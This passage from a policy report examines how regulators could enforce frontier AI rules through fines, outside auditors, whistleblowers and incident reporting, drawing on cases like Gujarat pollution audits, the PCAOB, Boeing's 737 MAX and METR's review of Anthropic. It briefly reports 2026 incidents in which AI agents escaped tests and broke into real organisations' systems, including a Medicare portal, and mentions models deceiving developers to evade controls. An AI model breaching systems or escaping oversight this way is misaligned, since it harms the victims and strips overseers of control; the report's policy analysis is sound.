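The answer affects more than two companies. Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If the exemption covers all these incidents, the EU's strongest powers do not apply to the models that outsiders know least about.

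### Two years to a fine under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act has required very large online platforms to control risks such as illegal content since August 2023. The Commission soon opened proceedings against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they still made other platforms take the law more seriously, although he cites no measurements.

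The Commission issued the first fine on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million after proceedings that had lasted almost exactly two years. Of the other cases, only the FTC's took less time.

| Case | From start of investigation to fine | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and Facebook | 16 months | $5 billion | Facebook paid; the FTC alleged new breaches in 2023 |
| Ireland and WhatsApp | 33 months | €225 million | WhatsApp went to court |
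| Ireland and Meta, over data transfers to the US | 33 months | €1.2 billion | Meta went to court |
| European Commission and X | 24 months | €120 million | X went to court |

At the same pace, a case the AI Office opened in December 2026 would end in a fine in December 2028. In those two years, the length of the cyber tasks that models can reliably complete would grow about 28-fold if the trend measured by Britain's AI Security Institute continued. Other developers would be unlikely to use a fine that late as guidance for their current models.

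The Commission moved much faster over TikTok Lite, an app that paid users in France and Spain to watch videos. It opened proceedings in April 2024 and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them two days later. It then promised not to bring them back, and the Commission made that promise legally binding 105 days after the case began. For the AI Office, a developer's binding commitment to keep autonomous agents off the open internet during tests might be more useful than a fine, because other developers could copy it immediately.

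### Daily penalties

Delay costs a company more if the penalty grows each day. A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in the US Congress on 24 September would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. At the maximum rate, the penalty for one violation would pass New York's and California's $1 million limit for a first offence after four days and reach about $91 million in a year.

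That would still be too little to deter the €300 million breach in the worked example, unless the breach lasted more than three years or the board counted many violations. It would suit cases where a company refuses to answer a question or delays a repair, but not an escape that is over within hours.

The EU's 2026 amendments let the Commission impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for breaches that involve AI systems on very large platforms or systems that a company builds on its own model. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be almost €7 million a day. The provisions on fines for the underlying models include no daily penalty.

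Companies also gain less from delay if the agency has plenty of time to fine them. Draft rules for the same group of AI systems give the Commission five years. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### Choosing a first case

The X decision is a useful model for a first case. The Commission had also been investigating how X dealt with illegal content and disinformation, where experts can disagree about what a platform should have done. It put those questions aside and ruled on three simpler ones: a misleading blue check mark that anyone could buy and anyone with an account could see, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and barriers to researchers who wanted public data.

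A good first case involves a clear duty, facts the agency can prove with its current staff, and a remedy that other firms will notice. The AI Office has several candidates for such a case.

| Possible case | How clear is the duty? | How hard is the proof? | What would others learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public summary of training data | Very clear | Easy, since anyone can look | The office does impose fines, but little about safety |
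| No answer, or a misleading one, to a binding request | Clear | Easy for silence, harder for a misleading answer | They have to answer truthfully |
| Poor security for a released model | Clear in general, vague in detail | Hard, and needs technical experts | How much protection is enough |
| An agent's escape from a test | Disputed | Fairly easy, since the companies disclosed the incidents | Whether the law covers unreleased models |

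Cases over missing summaries are the easiest to win, at least for models too new to benefit from the grace period that ends in August 2027. But fining a company for a missing summary would look odd if the office did nothing about the break-ins. If a company gives a false answer or withholds one, that would probably be the best first case, because all the office's later work depends on truthful replies. The office could also split an incident case, as the Commission did with X, and decide first whether the company had answered its questions properly.

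Losing in court could do the office lasting damage. If a court ruled that the AI Act does not cover escapes during testing, developers would no longer have to guess how strictly the office would treat one, because it could not fine them for it. They might also fight other cases that they would previously have settled. Before any ruling, the uncertainty gives the office some bargaining power, since a developer that fears losing may offer commitments.

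The Commission has lost large cases before. It fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for anticompetitive rebates, but the EU's highest court confirmed in 2024 that the Commission had lost the case. In 2022 judges annulled a €997 million fine against Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had not kept proper records of interviews. Avoiding procedural mistakes like this takes a small office less work than winning a dispute about the scope of the law. Rules in force since 10 August 2026 set out how the Commission must open proceedings, hear a company's reply to its preliminary findings and give access to the evidence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

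If an agency brings only cases it is certain to win, companies learn which duties it avoids enforcing and can treat them as optional. For testing, the EU may do better to change the law than to wait for a court ruling. The Digital Omnibus was in force by July 2026, eight months after the Commission proposed it. An amendment on escapes from tests would apply only to future incidents, but it could affect developers well before a contested fine did.

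## Can outside auditors do the work of government staff?

It takes technical experts to prove that a developer protected its model poorly, and most oversight agencies employ few of them. An agency can use third-party audits to bring in more people without adding them to the public payroll. But an auditor has a reason to go easy on a developer that hired it and can replace it next year.

### Auditors who reported what the factory wanted

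The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, where the pollution regulator doubled its inspections of some factories with little benefit. During the same period, the regulator let researchers change how its audits worked. Since 1996, a court order had required heavily polluting plants to submit annual audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

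The rules looked strict, since an auditor could lose its licence for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably making up at least part of their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of them, they changed four things:

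1. A lottery decided which auditor each plant had to use.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund, whatever it reported.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

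Under the old arrangement, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Repeat measurements showed that 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the limit. Under the new arrangement, that share dropped by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

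Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved rather than simply attracting more honest ones.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings, and a reputation for leniency still brings in business if plants choose their auditors. Repeat checks may also be less conclusive for AI, because two experts may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar results.

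### The board that inspects accountants

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company, until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services. In 2002, Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress also barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although a committee of independent directors must now make the choice.

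The board had around 900 staff and a budget of $400 million in 2025, almost all of it from fees on listed companies and brokers. It inspects accounting firms annually if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. In 2022 its inspectors examined parts of about 700 audits at some 160 firms. They read the auditor's working papers and ask why it accepted particular figures, but do not repeat the audit.

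They still find many problems. The share of examined audits in which the auditor had signed off without enough evidence rose from 34 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023, then fell to 39 percent in 2024. At the four largest American firms, it was 20 percent in 2024. The board mostly picks audits it considers risky, so the average audit is probably better than these figures suggest. A company's accounts can also be correct even if the audit was poorly supported.

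There is some evidence that auditors do better work when the board can inspect them. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with auditors in countries that kept its inspectors out. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. China kept the inspectors out until 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they examined there.

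Inspections lose much of their value if auditors know what inspectors will look at. Some partners at the accounting firm KPMG obtained the board's confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect, partly through a former board employee the firm had hired, and reworked the files on those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million as a result.

The board's position has become less secure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, which oversees the board, but the Senate's rules kept the measure out of the final law. The SEC then approved a 2026 budget of $362 million for the board, 9 percent less than the year before.

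### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, delegates even further. It lets a manufacturer's own employees check designs on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role when the company developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. By the time the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.

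The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as a system that would act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. Important FAA officials did not learn of the change and had an outdated safety assessment.

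In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

Investigators for the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees in this role said they felt undue pressure. They depended on Boeing for their careers, and raising a problem could delay an aircraft on which the company had staked billions of dollars.

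Understaffing was only part of the reason for the failure. A larger office would have had more chances to notice the change to MCAS, but it would still have needed someone to report the change. The FAA also delegated work on a new and dangerous feature that it did not yet understand well.

A December 2020 law required the FAA to approve each delegate individually and allowed it to fine managers who interfere with the delegates' work. The law also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and restricted delegation of new critical features until the FAA had reviewed them. In 2019, the agency had already taken back the final check on each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing do this check again in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors do it in the other weeks, so the agency can compare their findings with Boeing's.

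### Who evaluates AI developers now?

Most outside evaluation of frontier models comes from government testing institutes and a few small private organisations. The best known of these is METR, a nonprofit that has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their users, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

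METR takes no cash from developers for its evaluations. Donors pay for most of its work, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million, according to METR's *Updates*. Developers do give it model access and free tokens, the units of text they charge for. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that these are worth millions of dollars and that accepting them compromises METR's independence. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies.

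The information outside evaluators may see varies a lot, even between projects at one company. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model, received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not remove anything.

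On 15 October Anthropic announced that it would give METR much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It notes that the company had signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Accenture has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success because it helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models.

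Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervisors who work inside the largest banks. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic gave up the right to veto publication but can still demand redactions in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR can publicly criticise a redaction.

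METR's staff may see as much as a bank supervisor does, but unlike a bank supervisor, they cannot order the company to do anything, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its most thorough assessment so far on 5 November 2026, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps the company build the next one sooner, an overseer has less time to understand each model before a more capable one replaces it.

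METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the question from 12 August to 29 October, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data also included forecasts for a future model and several measures of training, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

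Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

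The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

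These figures were only part of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. It said the redactions protected confidential details that could help other developers move faster.

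That reason is plausible, because if several developers learned the same shortcuts, the whole industry might speed up and become harder to oversee. But readers cannot tell whether a particular redaction protects a research method or spares the company embarrassment. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

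Officials could use that table to decide what to ask for. They can see from it that Anthropic holds, for example, measures of algorithmic progress and analyses of what might slow its research down. The EU AI Office could demand such documents without making them public, as long as the request served a purpose under the AI Act. Mowshowitz backs a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR disclosed this, and also that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

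### What METR found in the private risk report

Anthropic had published its own account of these risks in August. According to Brinsa, the public version described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. METR could also read a less certain private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

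The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, held the personal view that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

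METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

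In May, METR (2026) had also reviewed an earlier report from Anthropic, agreeing that the risk from automated research was very low but judging the company's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on other evidence, including its tests of the model.

These reviews count against the strongest version of Gyges's criticism, that METR's ties to Anthropic make it useless as a check. METR found errors, published them and contradicted the company on an important point. But it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions, and it has said of an earlier review that its practices would not work against a developer determined to game them. Its record is good evidence of what an outside evaluator can find at a company that welcomes one, but much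 weaker evidence for a company with something to hide.

### What a law could require

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice asks signatories to have independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. A provider can skip this if its model is about as safe as one already tested, or if it looked for suitable evaluators early enough and couldn't find any. Otherwise, the provider chooses the evaluators and normally pays them, much as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before the reform. The Digital Services Act more firmly requires very large platforms to have an independent audit every year, but they too choose and pay the auditor.

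California has twice come close to requiring audits. In 2024 the legislature passed a bill that would have required them every year, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. An early version of SB 53, which the state adopted instead, would have introduced audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. Newsom's September 2026 order to speed up a system of independent safety audits revives the idea.

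In 2019 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, made the more ambitious proposal that governments license private regulators. The government would set the level of safety it wanted, and each AI developer would have to buy oversight from one of several licensed firms, which would compete to find better ways of reaching that level. Officials would then have to check only the licensed firms. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given developers some protection in lawsuits if an approved private body had certified them, but it did not pass.

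Competition among AI verifiers could make tests cheaper and better, but also more lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many top-rated securities later failed. A government that licensed verifiers would have to be willing to revoke a licence, which is hard if there are only two or three verifiers and every developer needs one.

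The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is working on what an audit should contain, but does not audit companies itself. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. With a large group of outside researchers, AVERI has proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest roughly matches the best current practice, in which an auditor spends a limited time at a company and trusts much of what the company says. An audit at the highest level would be reliable enough for a treaty between states that expect each other to cheat.

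Levels like these would help a small agency, which could require a particular level without writing its own manual. The public would also know how much an audit could have missed, so a developer could not present ten days of testing as a full investigation.

### When can an agency rely on someone else's check?

The four cases differ mainly in who controls the checker and whether anyone repeats its work.

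| | Gujarat after the reform | Auditors of listed companies | Boeing's delegates before 2019 | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | Researchers, by lottery | The company's independent directors | Boeing, with FAA oversight | Anthropic and METR, by agreement |
| Who pays? | A common fund | The company | Boeing | Mostly donors; Anthropic gives free tokens |
| Who checks the work? | Engineers, for a random fifth of readings | PCAOB, for a sample of audits | A small FAA office | No public body |
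| What can officials see? | The full report | The auditor's working papers | Whatever Boeing and its delegates pass on | The redacted version, unless they can demand more |

An agency can rely most on outside auditors if it assigns them to developers, pays them from a fund that developers finance, and repeats some of their work without warning. The auditors should send the agency their full findings, even if the public gets a shorter version. Careless auditors need to face a penalty, such as losing their licence. The agency should keep the newest and most dangerous questions for its own staff until it understands them, because delegating too early can miss serious risks, as happened when the FAA left Boeing to review MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX.

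Random assignment is harder with AI developers than with factories. A lottery between three or four qualified auditors would often pick the same one again, and an auditor reassigned from OpenAI to Anthropic would know a rival's secrets. The agency could instead choose each auditor itself and assign a separate team to each company for a few years at a time.

Each additional auditor also gives attackers another place to steal secrets from. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models, and in May tried and failed to reach its internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

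### Eighteen officials to check 36 auditors

METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 0.6 person-years, to answer one large question about one company. At that rate, an agency that wanted ten such questions answered each year at each of six developers would need 60 × 0.6 = 36 auditors, or six per company, which is the size of METR's team at Anthropic.

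Repeating a fifth of this work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, would take about seven officials if each repeat took as long as the original. Six more could each follow one developer, read the full audit reports and make sure the company fixed what the auditors found. Perhaps another five would license and assign the auditors, run the common fund and bring cases. That makes 18 officials, or about 15 if they repeated only a tenth of the work and 25 if they repeated two fifths.

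Eighteen people would be half the EU AI Office's enforcement staff, and a fifth of the 90 needed for six developers at the lowest staffing level of the American bank teams. New York's DIGIT would still be far too small. Officials who repeat only a fifth of the work could also miss claims that an auditor wrongly approved. They would have a 20 percent chance of rechecking a single such claim, and a 67 percent chance of rechecking at least one if there were five.

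The 36 auditors would cost $9 million a year at the $250,000 salary assumed earlier for a supervisor, or $1.5 million per developer, which a levy could easily cover. Finding them would be harder. METR, the most experienced private evaluator, had about 35 employees in September, according to Gyges, and only some of them evaluate models. If an agency announced mandatory audits tomorrow, it would probably have to compete with the auditors and developers for the same few experts.

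## Can whistleblowers and incident reports make up for missing inspectors?

Most of the people who can judge whether a developer's safety test was good are employed by a developer. Some of them will see a breach in their ordinary work. If one reports it, the agency learns in an hour what an inspector might need months to find.

In the earlier example, an agency that expects to lose some of its cases has to discover about half of all breaches to deter one worth €300 million. If ten employees know about a breach, the agency reaches that level when each has a 7 percent chance of reporting it. If three know, each needs a 21 percent chance. This assumes that employees decide independently, but the same contract or fear may silence all of them.

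### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought it to light. Employees did so in 17 percent of cases, journalists and industry regulators in 13 percent each, auditors in 10 percent, and the SEC in only 7 percent. The employees' share may be too low, because some of them may have secretly tipped off a journalist or an analyst. The study cannot cover frauds that nobody discovered.

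Of the employees who came forward and whose names became public, 82 percent said their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. These rewards matter most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds there, compared with 14 percent in other industries, and the difference remained after they allowed for other features of the industries. They found no sign that the job protection Congress introduced in 2002 had any effect. This is discouraging because AI laws mostly offer employees protection but no reward.

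### What the SEC gets for its rewards

In 2010 Congress extended the idea to securities law. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million. The awards come from a fund made up of sanctions paid by lawbreakers.

Whistleblower tips to the SEC rose from 12,322 in fiscal year 2022 to about 27,000 in 2025, according to the agency's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Two people sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips. Awards vary widely from year to year. They reached nearly $600 million in 2023, almost half of it from a single award, and fell to just over $60 million in 2025. In 2026 the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

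By September 2024 the programme had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Awards in the two years since have brought the total to at least $2.4 billion. No award can exceed 30 percent of the money collected, so these cases, some of which other agencies pursued, must have brought in at least $8 billion.

Few people at the SEC handle incoming tips. The SEC (2024) told Senator Chuck Grassley that its whistleblower office had about 24 staff, who spend much of their time on award claims. Another office of about 44 people sorts more than 40,000 tips, complaints and referrals a year, or roughly four per person per working day. Far more investigators follow up the good tips, so an AI agency could not expect similar results from only the 70 or so people needed to staff two such offices.

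Some research suggests that the programme also deters fraud. The accounting researchers Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies whose staff had just become eligible for rewards with companies whose staff could already claim them under state laws. They estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent. Andrew Call and colleagues found that cases with a whistleblower started sooner and ended in higher penalties. That comparison is weaker evidence, because employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds.

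Rewards paid as a share of fines only work if the fines are large. Thirty percent of the €1.5 billion fine in the worked example would be €450 million, enough to make up for a ruined career. Thirty percent of a $1 million fine, the cap in New York and California, would be $300,000, which may be less than a year's pay for a senior AI researcher. Payment is also slow. In 2022 SEC whistleblowers waited more than a year on average for a final decision on their award, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022), though before late 2019 the wait had been nearly four years.

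### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA began inviting reports of such mistakes in 1975. Many pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting them. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller describes what happened, and at least two analysts read the report. NASA then removes anything that could identify the person, warns the FAA or the industry about urgent hazards, and adds the report to a public database.

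People who report get limited immunity in return. If the FAA learns of the same violation another way, it will not fine them or suspend their licence, provided they filed within ten days, acted unintentionally and had no violation in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. The system has collected more than two million reports, although nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented. The reports also don't measure how common a mistake is, because people choose what to send.

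AI developers could use a similar system for unintended incidents, such as an agent's escape from a test. The British or American testing institute could collect the reports, as NASA does in aviation, since neither can punish a developer. Immunity would not cover a company that had knowingly skipped a safeguard. Anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation because there are only about six developers, so a competitor could often guess which one had filed a report. Even so, the other five could use the report to check their own test environments for the same weakness.

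### What protection do AI employees have?

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. A developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

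This definition excludes contractors who run tests and product engineers who happen to notice a faulty safety test. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but many worrying practices at AI developers are legal.

People who work with AI providers can write directly to the EU's AI Office through a confidential whistleblower tool. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. That protection is of less certain value to an employee in San Francisco, who would have to challenge a dismissal in an American court.

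The United States has no equivalent federal law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Grassley introduced with senators from both parties in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers even if the company has broken no law. They could not sign away this protection, but the bill offers no reward for reporting. Existing securities law covers some of the same cases, since a developer that misleads its investors about safety may be committing a violation that the SEC would reward a whistleblower for reporting.

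Legal protection does little for an employee whose savings depend on the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares were worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox published them. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements also discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to do so.

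A regulator can act against agreements that restrict whistleblowing. In fiscal year 2024 the SEC brought 11 cases against firms and people who had obstructed whistleblowers, including one in which a JPMorgan company paid $18 million over the terms of its settlements with clients. But even without a restrictive contract, an employee who holds shares in a developer loses money if a tip leads the authorities to take its main model off the market.

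### When officials heard about the incidents of 2026

| Incident | When it happened or became public | When officials learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 2026 | The EU learned from a company blog post, according to a member of the European Parliament |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | Anthropic made it public on 31 July | By 31 July at the latest |
| OpenAI agent at an Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | The Australian government learned in September |

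Keshav Narayan (2026) explains in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had switched off safeguards for the test. Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, publicly criticised how the EU had found out about the break-in, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. If Benifei was right, OpenAI's notification under the Act came after the blog post.

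Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on the day the European Commission presented its new enforcement powers, McNeil notes.

The Australian case had the longest delay. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia now plans an AI safety regulator with binding rules for frontier developers.

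### Would the reporting deadlines have helped?

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is the shortest of the American ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The EU's deadline depends on the type of harm.

| Rule | Time to report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | DIGIT |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases |
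| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | AI Office |
| EU code of practice, for companies that signed it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office |

If OpenAI had noticed the Medicare breach on 30 June, even California's 15-day deadline would have passed by mid-July. But none of these rules would have required the company to tell Australia. Each law requires companies to report to its own agency, and neither the organisation an agent breaks into nor its government has a right to a copy. It would be simple to add a duty to warn the victim, who usually has the most urgent need to know.

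The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. Under California's law, the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, so it would not qualify on those grounds. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's lawyers could argue either way about whether the break-in met those conditions. The same dispute could arise in New York despite its 72-hour deadline, because its law is largely in line with California's, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Both states would learn more if they also required reports of near misses, in which an agent leaves its test environment but does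 no lasting harm.

A deadline also starts only once a company knows about the incident. If OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach until September, a 72-hour rule would have made no difference. Developers may have missed some of the unreported incidents that the EU's Scientific Panel warned about. An agency can partly make up for this by taking reports from others, such as the organisations that AI agents break into. About 38 percent of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2024 were outsiders. California's emergency office must accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers.

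### Who reads the reports?

The investigators in the Madoff case and the FDA's inspectors at Ranbaxy both had detailed tips and took years to act on them. For a small agency, following up a report takes far more time than receiving it. Suppose six developers each report 20 incidents a year, and an official needs two days to check each one. That is 240 days of work, slightly more than one person does in a year. The EU's two enforcement units could manage this easily, but it would take up all of the time of DIGIT's first full-time employee. New York has arranged some help for DIGIT with a different task, reviewing companies' safety frameworks. Chip Dispatch reports that DIGIT will do this with a new research centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital funding.

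The public could send many more complaints. Besides the whistleblower tool, the AI Office has a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models and another that anyone can use, according to 高. The SEC's two prolific correspondents show how easily a few people can fill an open channel, and chatbots have made it easier to write a plausible complaint. An agency with 35 enforcement staff should therefore keep insiders' tips separate and have someone technical read them first.

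States could share the work. Keshav Narayan proposes that New York send confidential safety reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which would require no new legislation. The states could then compare what a developer tells each of them, for example by checking California's summaries of internal-use risks against New York's quarterly assessments. Illinois, whose law takes effect in 2027, could also join.

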